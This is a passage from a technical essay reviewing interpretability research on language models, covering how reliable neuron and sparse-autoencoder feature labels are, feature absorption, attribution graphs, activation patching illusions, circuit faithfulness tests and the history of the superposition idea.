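| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The low figure for random sentences suggests that the annotators weren't imagining the patterns. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern in the top ten is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent a concept. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. The samples were small, with five to eight neurons from each dataset in the table. The annotators also had different standards, and one found 0.56 patterns per set while another found 1.6.

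A geographic example illustrates the researchers' explanation. The northernmost villages in Italy are mostly German-speaking and Alpine, while those in mainland Norway are mostly fishing villages. Someone who saw only the Italian villages might conclude that "north" means "German-speaking". The villages in each group are alike because they are close together, and the two groups differ because the countries are in different places.

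BERT represents each sentence as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using only its point, so the datasets occupy different regions. Sentences close together also tend to have similar content. The ten sentences that score highest along any direction may therefore come from one small neighborhood and share a topic that has little to do with the direction itself.

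To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbors. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern (an average score of 0.026) than for those without one (0.010). The difference is statistically reliable, but both scores are low out of a maximum of 1, so it is unclear how much of the effect this explains. Unusual sentences also contributed. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 10%.

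Some neurons did track something general. The researchers divided the sentences in each dataset into five bands by activation and counted how often 915 common tokens appeared in each band. For 1.9% of neuron-token pairs, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands in all four datasets. Five random values rise or fall steadily once in 60 tries, and would do so in four independent datasets about once in 13 million. These tokens were often everyday words such as "can", "is" and "was", which someone reading ten striking sentences about songs would be unlikely to notice.

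### How accurate automated labels are

In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real values. Only 0.6% of the neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of these labels.

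Huang and colleagues checked whether a label was too broad by having another model list 20 words or phrases that fit it, putting each into a sentence, and measuring whether the neuron fired. They checked whether it was too narrow by searching a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and asking the model whether the label covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. A neuron whose label had exactly these scores would fire on 64 of every 100 texts that fit the label, and on another 64 that didn't. The neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels still did far better with the right neurons than with random ones, with an F1 score of 0.56 compared with 0.

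The original scores missed these errors because they were based on only ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages mention 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

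Vague wording makes some labels hard to test. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behavior as their labels suggested. In their example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", and the researchers replace the values of neurons labeled for years with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons supply the year, the model should answer "2001". In tasks about verb tenses and capital cities, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons labeled for numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen by measuring which ones fired on numbers. A label that roughly describes when a neuron fires can therefore still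 be a poor guide to which neurons to edit.

Those results concern individual neurons in an old model, and SAE features are often easier to describe. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors* turned some of its feature labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half of these labels had F1 scores of at least 99.5 out of 100, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

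Some broad labels are badly wrong. Neuronpedia's label for one feature referred to web development, but texts written to match the label never activated it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) found that the feature responds to Dart, a programming language. *SAGE* (2025), a system that writes new inputs to test its own guesses, found a feature that fires on the ending of "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Both examples were chosen to promote new labeling methods, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. *DECODE* (2026) instead brings human review back into the process.

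A feature's label score can also depend heavily on which examples happen to be drawn. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models while varying the dataset, the random draw of examples, the labeling model or the label's wording. One common score measures how well a model using the label can tell activating passages from random ones. When only the draw changed, stable differences between features accounted for 18% of the variance in this score in one model and 7% in the other. On this score and two of the other three tested, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict.

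Part of the reason may be that many features deserve similar scores, so a little noise is enough to reorder them. Averages were much steadier, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688 across four datasets in the smaller model. An average can therefore fairly describe a whole SAE, while a list of its "ten most interpretable features" may depend more on which data was sampled than on the features.

### Features that miss similar texts

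When a unit doesn't fire on a text that fits its label, either the label is too broad or the unit fires inconsistently. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by testing features without using labels. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature, 10 with the strongest activations and 5 sampled with a preference for strong ones. A language model read the passages and wrote 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages on which it fires. For example, if all the original passages mention watermelons, the model might write about a watermelon-eating contest. A feature that fires on 7 of the 10 new passages has a sensitivity of 0.7.

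In an SAE with about 1 million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features that could be tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Most of these also did well on sensitivity, but 82 of them, or 6%, scored 0.5 or less, including 23 that scored 0.2 or less. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a good label score is a weak sign that a feature fires reliably.

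A low sensitivity could also mean that the language model had written poor imitations. To check, annotators compared new texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The check supports the method overall, though at least one of the researchers was among the annotators. A few individual results are still doubtful. Eight features with high label scores had a sensitivity of zero, in three cases perhaps because the generated texts began with the triggering words and so had no context before them.

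The larger limitation is that the researchers could test only some features. They excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when their examples were cut to about 20 tokens. These filters removed 51% of the sampled features in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 79% in those with about 1 million. In a separate group of 112 smaller SAEs, average sensitivity rose from 0.83 to 0.98 when the researchers removed features that failed on shortened examples. Some of that difference comes from the shortening itself. Still, the finding that most features held up applies to common features that need little context, and rare or complex features might do worse.

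The generated texts also resemble the original examples in style and usually in language, so sensitivity doesn't measure how far a feature's concept extends. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Converting a sentence from one alphabet to the other changes none of its words. Karne selected features in Google's Gemma 3 27B that fired on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian version, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

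| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded English | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. An auditor who used such a feature to search for a topic would miss some Serbian texts and could not tell this from the label.

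The gap between Serbian and the other languages is probably exaggerated, because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. That choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne suggests that features work better on forms of writing that were common in the model's training data, which fits the order of the results but is unproven. The test also covered only the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as a miss could have fired earlier. Where one feature failed, another with a similar meaning may have fired instead.

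### Why a feature for S skips "short"

Something like this substitution happens within English too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied feature 6510 in Gemma 2 2B, which seemed to fire on words beginning with S. It detected these words fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, but didn't fire on "short". The model could still spell "short", and a probe could read the word's first letter from the model's activations. Feature 1085 fired instead, and its dashboard suggests that it represents the word "short".

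The researchers call this feature absorption and trace it to the way SAEs learn. Let **s** be the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for everything else about "short". Suppose both have length 1 and are perpendicular, so that the model's activation at "short" is **s** + **t**. An SAE can reproduce this exactly in two ways:

| | Features that fire on "short" | Sum of strengths |
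|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with S" at 1, "short" at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | "short" at 1.41, with its direction changed to (**s** + **t**)/√2 | 1.41 |

Training penalizes the sum of activation strengths, so it favors absorption. The S feature still fires on other words beginning with S, so its top examples look perfect.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial dataset with four known features. An SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one. "Short", for example, occurs only with "starts with S". They also proved that absorption lowers the training penalty in this setting.

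In Gemma, switching off feature 1085, the "short" feature, greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Switching it off no longer had much effect once the part of its direction that matched the probe for S had been removed. This is good evidence that the model's information about the letter was passing through this feature.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those that allowed fewer to fire at once. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower under the same two conditions. It averaged 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with about 1 million, and at a given size it was lower when fewer features could fire. Absorption could explain part of this decline, since a larger SAE has room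 for more specific features that can take over from general ones, but Tian and colleagues didn't measure how much.

First letters are convenient to test because anyone can check the answer, and researchers still use them to judge new designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026). But first letters may not be typical concepts, since every word has one and thousands of words share each letter. The measure also counts only clear cases, in which the general feature doesn't fire at all and one specific feature dominates, so it probably underestimates absorption. Researchers don't yet know how often a feature for a concept like deception has similar gaps, because it is hard to assemble an unbiased set of texts about such a concept.

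### Attention heads beyond the original task

Researchers often name an attention head after the task in which they found it, so the name, like a label, can be too narrow or too broad. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to check several heads from earlier research against a wide range of text. One was a "line width" head, which helps a model track the length of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the head also linked the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two halves of years. These three behaviors covered most of the examples the researchers saw.

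The three patterns on the screen might still come from one operation inside the head, so the researchers plotted the head's internal activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The three behaviors formed separate clusters, which supports the idea that the head does three different things. Luger and colleagues say this was about as clean an example as they had found, but they treat such plots as a source of hypotheses because directions with a lot of variation may not affect attention. A stronger test would be to split the head into three simpler heads and show that together they reproduce its output, which nobody has yet done for this head.

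Earlier work had identified a second head as selecting the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples on ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. It seemed to find whatever the model had marked as relevant and copy it, whether that was an answer, the sentiment of a passage or something in a dialogue. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general behavior, which would make the original description correct but too narrow. They are unsure because they examined only a handful of examples, and their description is too loose to predict what the head will do on new text.

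The third case concerned a head that seemed to attend to the item that didn't belong. Examples from ordinary text showed it attending between places and people, and an obvious guess was that it linked teams to their players. But in a test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of to Modrić, who did. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

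This is strong evidence that the head can pick out the odd city in such sentences. But when Luger and colleagues went back to the ordinary text, many examples still didn't fit this rule. Some had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region with no odd one among them. They concluded that they had found only part of what the head does with places.

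## Circuit diagrams tested by intervention

A label describes a single unit, while a circuit diagram is a larger claim that certain units affect one another and together produce the model's answer. Researchers can test that claim by changing some activations and checking whether the rest of the model responds as expected from the diagram. Such an intervention is better evidence than a plausible drawing, but it can still mislead, partly because researchers often run it with the same simplifications they used to make the drawing.

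### From one prompt to a graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". They drew an attribution graph to find out whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorized a link between Dallas and Austin. The method for drawing the graph comes from a companion paper by Ameisen and colleagues.

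The method starts by replacing part of the model. Each layer of a transformer normally contains an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate these blocks. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the blocks' outputs from their inputs, and a single feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one.

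The substitute only roughly matches the original model. For an 18-layer research model, the version with the largest dictionary chose the same next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because the researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

When the researchers study a single prompt, they therefore correct the substitute model. They add back whatever its features failed to reproduce and fix the attention weights at the values the original model computed. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

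The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops there. In one test, Haiku refused a scrambled-text request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal.

The fixed attention weights can hide the most interesting step. When Haiku correctly picked "(B) 1945" as the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature that fires on text after "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

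The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features are off. The team found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

The next step is to calculate the connections. If a feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature's input. To rank nodes by importance, the researchers take the absolute value of every contribution and scale the contributions entering each node so that they add up to 1. If **M** is the table of these shares, the total influence of each node on each other node is:

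**M** + **M**² + **M**³ + …

**M** covers direct connections, **M**² covers two-step paths, and so on. Influence is computed from absolute values, so a feature that raises the score of "Austin" and one that lowers it by the same amount have equal influence. A high rank therefore doesn't mean a feature supports the answer.

### How pruning can hide Texas

The software then prunes the graph. A threshold of 0.8 keeps the top nodes that together account for up to 80% of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary and explain that they set them by hand to balance detail against readability. For one prompt about an acronym, the threshold had these effects:

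| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features still in the graph.

Pruning can also change what a reader concludes from the diagram. Suppose in the Dallas graph, the output "Austin" depends entirely on one "say Austin" feature. That feature gets 10% of its input directly from a "Dallas" feature and 90% from five "Texas" features, 18% from each. The "Texas" features get all their input from "Dallas".

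| Feature | Influence on "Austin" | Share of total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Say Austin" | 1.00 | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| "Dallas" | 0.10 + 5 × 0.18 = 1.00 | 34.5% | 69.0% |
| First "Texas" feature | 0.18 | 6.2% | 75.2% |
| Second | 0.18 | 6.2% | 81.4% |
| Third | 0.18 | 6.2% | 87.6% |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Fifth | 0.18 | 6.2% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.7, only "Dallas" and "say Austin" remain in the diagram, and the model appears to have memorized the answer. Raising the threshold to 0.9 keeps three Texas features as well, so the model appears to have reasoned in two steps. The network is the same, and 90% of the influence runs through Texas. The Texas features disappear at 0.7 because that influence is split among five features and the software ranks each one separately.

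*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) examined 100 prompts like the Dallas one, using another model, Gemma 2 2B. For one prompt, the pruned graph contained no feature for the intermediate state or country. Pruning may have removed the feature, or the transcoder may have had no such feature that fired.

### Grouping and naming by hand

Researchers next group features into the labeled boxes of the finished diagram, because features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature they found was active on only some.

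Grouping features means judging which part of each feature's meaning matters. One feature in the "Texas" group in the Dallas diagram responds to text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues included it because its connection to Texas seemed relevant to the prompt, unlike its connection to law.

Researchers can mislabel even simple features. In addition problems, the researchers could check a feature against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that they had mislabeled several features when they relied on text examples alone. One feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 being added to a number ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature labeled "harmful request" this way, because there is no complete list of cases to test.

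The finished diagram usually omits features that the researchers consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those indicating that a prompt is about math. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behavior these simplified diagrams account for. A public, human-made diagram of the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B groups 21 features into five boxes, but only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer runs through those features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025).

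Fully annotating one graph can take a researcher one or two hours, so several teams have tried to automate the work. Patel and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. Another language model then tried to pick which of ten features belonged to a described group. It succeeded 67% of the time with human-made groups and 81% with automatic ones of similar size. This shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but they may still have no effect on the answer of the model being studied.

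### What an intervention can confirm

Lindsey and colleagues tested their Dallas diagram by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital". When they then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

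This is good evidence for the two-step route. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the diagram to fit the results. The evidence doesn't rule out that the model also relied on memorization, and the graph did include direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Some confirmed arrows are uninformative. Suppose feature A contributes 2 to the input of feature B. With attention weights fixed, setting A to zero removes that 2 by simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues say that experiments are "nearly forced" to confirm such direct effects. The real test is whether the change then affects a third feature, C, and the answer as predicted. The "Sacramento" result is therefore more persuasive than the drop in "Texas".

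The researchers also choose how strongly to intervene and in which layers. Setting features to zero often changes the answer too little, so they commonly set them to negative multiples of their original values. They try several ranges of layers and usually report the one with the largest effect. Both choices make it easier to find some effect in the expected direction.

An addition example shows that a neat interpretation can fit one intervention and fail on another. Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues report both results and warn against reading much into the first.

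They also switched off every feature in turn across 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are useful guides to which features affect which. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The later arrows in a long chain are therefore less certain than the first.

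Birardi and Paulo added the control that many case studies lack. For each of the 49 states other than Texas, they started with a prompt about a city in that state. They suppressed features for the state and amplified features from the Dallas graph, trying to make the model answer "Austin". They compared four ways of choosing the features:

| Features changed | Successful swaps out of 49 |
|---|---|
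| Automatic groups | 40 |
| Human-made groups for the Dallas graph | 38 |
| Features with the most influence, ignoring groups | 6 |
| Random features from the same layers | 0 |

The comparison with influential features matters most, because it shows that the groups are more than a selection of powerful parts of the network. The researchers also let the attention weights change during these interventions, which makes success less automatic. But they searched for the best combination of groups and amplification strength for each pair, so the results show what the groups can do under favorable settings.

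The automatic method did less well on some other subjects. It redirected the answer in 73% of swaps between state capitals, 78% of swaps between fictional characters and their authors, 42% of swaps for the founders of companies that make certain products, and 19% of swaps for painters' first names.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One of their best-known results is that Haiku can plan a rhyme before writing the line, though they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

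Other groups have reproduced the method. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that its best transcoder matched the original model's tokens 59% of the time, similar to Anthropic's result. In their part of *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers from several organizations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, along with some parts that nobody could interpret. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. According to the review, error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

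The public tools have since filled some of the gaps. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced that users could run interventions in Neuronpedia's viewer. Neuronpedia later added graphs that also trace attention.

Automation lets researchers search many more graphs, though most may contain nothing of interest. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had a language model choose the 10 most promising. They judged two of those interesting. In one, the model under study completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". This suggests that it was already representing a river, but the researchers didn't intervene on those features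 to check.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Activation patching works on the original model, whereas attribution graphs depend on a trained substitute for it. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the activation of one component. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component can carry information about the location.

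Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a related method called causal tracing. They added noise to the model's representation of the subject in a factual prompt, so that it could no longer recall the fact, then restored one internal state at a time. A heatmap showed how much each restored state brought back the correct answer. The researchers used it to identify the middle layers as important, and changed facts by editing the weights there.

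Hase and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the brightest layer in such a heatmap is a poor guide to where to edit, though it is natural to assume otherwise. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) recount in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can succeed even in weights where the fact supposedly isn't stored.

These results are compatible. The heatmap shows that restoring a particular state is enough to recover the answer after a particular kind of damage, but the weights in that layer may not store the fact, and changing other layers might also change the answer. A successful edit shows that changing a layer can override the original answer, but not where that answer came from.

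Comparing a model before and after an edit also requires a baseline. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited single facts in Gemma 2 2B, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compared the model's attribution graphs from before and after each edit. Across 500 edits, about 94% of the nodes in the edited model's graphs counted as new. The researchers then measured how much activations changed on prompts about subjects whose facts the edit should not have affected. Only 14% of the nodes had a change larger than nearly all of these background changes.

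To test the nodes they had found, they switched groups of them on or off in the unedited model. Switching on the nodes associated with the new answer raised that answer's score more than switching on an equal number of generally influential nodes. Their selected nodes were no better than the influential ones at suppressing the old answer, and were sometimes worse. The transcoder was trained on the unedited model and fit the edited one less well on the edited facts, so some apparent changes in the circuit could come from this poorer fit.

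### Activating a dormant pathway

An edit or a patch can change the answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in the space of activations. If **a** and **b** are a component's activations on two prompts and **v** is a direction of length 1, patching from the first prompt into the second gives:

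patched activation = **b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**)**v**

Suppose a component's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for both, but raising it to 1 would cause the model to answer "Paris". The activations are therefore **a** = (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and **b** = (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The model gets the location from another component.

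Now take the diagonal direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have values of 0.71 and −0.71 along it, a difference of 1.41. The patch adds 1.41**v**, which is (1, 1), to the Colosseum's activation, with this result:

| What the researcher patches | Patched activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | Rome |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | Rome |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | Rome |
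| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | Paris |

Neither coordinate carries the location to the output in normal use, although the diagonal direction seems to encode it. The first coordinate differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the answer, and the second can affect the answer but is inactive for both prompts. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first coordinate to activate the second, and so affects the answer.

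This can happen in real models because an MLP has many directions that have no effect on later layers. Some methods search for whichever direction changes the answer most when patched, and they can easily find a misleading one. Makelov and colleagues found an example in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Patching one direction in an MLP layer seemed to change the model's representation of where the names were, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

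They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total that layers pass to one another, and further experiments supported that direction. Patching a direction can locate something real, but a changed answer isn't enough to prove that it has. This may also explain the findings on editing, because patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a simple edit of the weights. So an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never held the fact.

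Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, since some intuitive and desirable explanations would also meet the definition. They also argue that the examples found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

The arithmetic in the table fits two descriptions. Patching the opposite diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, −1) and pushes the model away from "Paris". The component could therefore have two real representations of the location whose effects cancel, or it could have none. Makelov and colleagues consider the first implausible because it would imply such canceling pairs in a great many layers. A researcher can still detect the situation by also patching the whole component, and by separately patching the part of the direction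 that later layers use and the part they ignore. If only the two parts together change the answer, the direction is weak evidence about how the model normally works.

### When several circuits fit

Another common test keeps a proposed circuit intact, ablates (switches off) the rest of the network and measures how much of the behavior remains. Researchers may ablate units by setting them to zero, to their average values or to their values on a different prompt, and this choice can affect the result. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that scores on such tests are very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in the ablation method.

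Whether a circuit passes an intervention test can depend on how the researcher treats the units outside it. Suppose a model answers correctly when its score is above 0. The proposed circuit contributes 3, a unit outside it contributes 5 on every prompt, and a constant subtracts 6, for a total of 2. If the researcher sets the outside unit to its average, which is also 5, the total is still 2 and the circuit passes. If the researcher sets the unit to zero, the total falls to 3 − 6 = −3 and the same circuit fails.

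More than one circuit can also pass an intervention test for the same behavior. If either of two units is enough to produce the answer, the behavior survives when a researcher removes just one of them. Each test supports a diagram that includes only the remaining unit, so neither diagram describes the whole mechanism.

The choice of substitute model can also change the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a simpler kind, in which each feature writes to only one layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the simpler transcoder's graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another. The researchers acknowledge that if the original model uses this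 loop, the shorter graph is unfaithful on that point.

Addition is a more serious case. Attribution graphs show features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Hanna and colleagues cite other research suggesting that models place numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the Clock algorithm. They report that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes into separate features, because they are trained to preserve information, not geometry. Each graph also covers only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, whereas researchers found the helix by comparing many. Lookup features can be enough to predict how interventions affect a given sum without revealing the general method that connects those features.

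## How the view of single neurons changed from 2020 to 2026

A model's addition can look like a lookup table or a helix, depending partly on which units researchers choose to visualize. Since 2023, many have visualized features from sparse autoencoders or transcoders because they believed single neurons were too tangled to interpret. That belief came in large part from a few pictures of one image network. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped publish those pictures argued that nearly everyone, including the original team, had misread them.

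### Cats, cars and dogs

Synthesized images for one neuron in Inception-V1 showed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. These images became a standard illustration of a polysemantic neuron, and AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses them to explain the idea to newcomers.

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described a circuit containing a neuron that detected cars. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. The team concluded that the network was storing the car signal among unrelated neurons, and that later neurons could recover it from their combined activity. They called this superposition.

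The same project had no trouble with some other neurons. *Curve Detectors* sorted pictures by how strongly they activated the network's curve neurons and found no meaningful second function at either weak or strong activations. Neurons deeper in the network were harder to understand. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese account of the dispute, researchers at the time thought people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in the last layer.

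### Six concepts in four neurons

A small example shows why superposition would be useful to a network and a problem for anyone studying it. Suppose a layer has four neurons and has to represent six concepts. It can give each concept its own pair of neurons:

| Concept | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 and 2 |
| Car front | 1 and 3 |
| Violin | 1 and 4 |
| Bridge | 2 and 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 and 4 |
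| Clock | 3 and 4 |

If each active neuron has the value 1, a later neuron can detect cat faces by adding neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and setting negative results to zero. A cat face gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while a car front gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and leaves the detector off. The scheme works only for concepts that rarely occur together, because a cat face and a clock together activate all four neurons and turn on all six detectors.

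Neuron 1's top-activating examples would show cats, cars and violins. A viewer would find nothing that connects them, because the combination is arbitrary. If real networks store concepts this way, single neurons are the wrong units to study, and a sparse autoencoder, which looks for six directions in the four numbers, is a sensible remedy.

Polysemanticity doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that a neuron responds to unrelated things from superposition, which is one explanation of it. If a cat sets two neurons to (1, 1) and a car sets them to (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are perpendicular and there are as many neurons as concepts. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore weak evidence for superposition. The circuit was better evidence, because it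 seemed to show the network taking a clean car signal and spreading it across several neurons.

Some of the support came from other studies. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues showed that tiny networks trained on artificial data overlap features when those features are rare. Other researchers later used probes to find apparent cases of this in real language models.

### The move to sparse autoencoders

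In 2023 Bricken and colleagues wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding" and used sparse autoencoders instead. When a rater scored the neurons of their small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, Bills and colleagues produced automated labels for GPT-2's neurons in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

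These scores are very low. Superposition could explain them, but so could poor labels, badly chosen examples or a network that has learned its task badly. Neither team could tell from the scores alone which of these was responsible.

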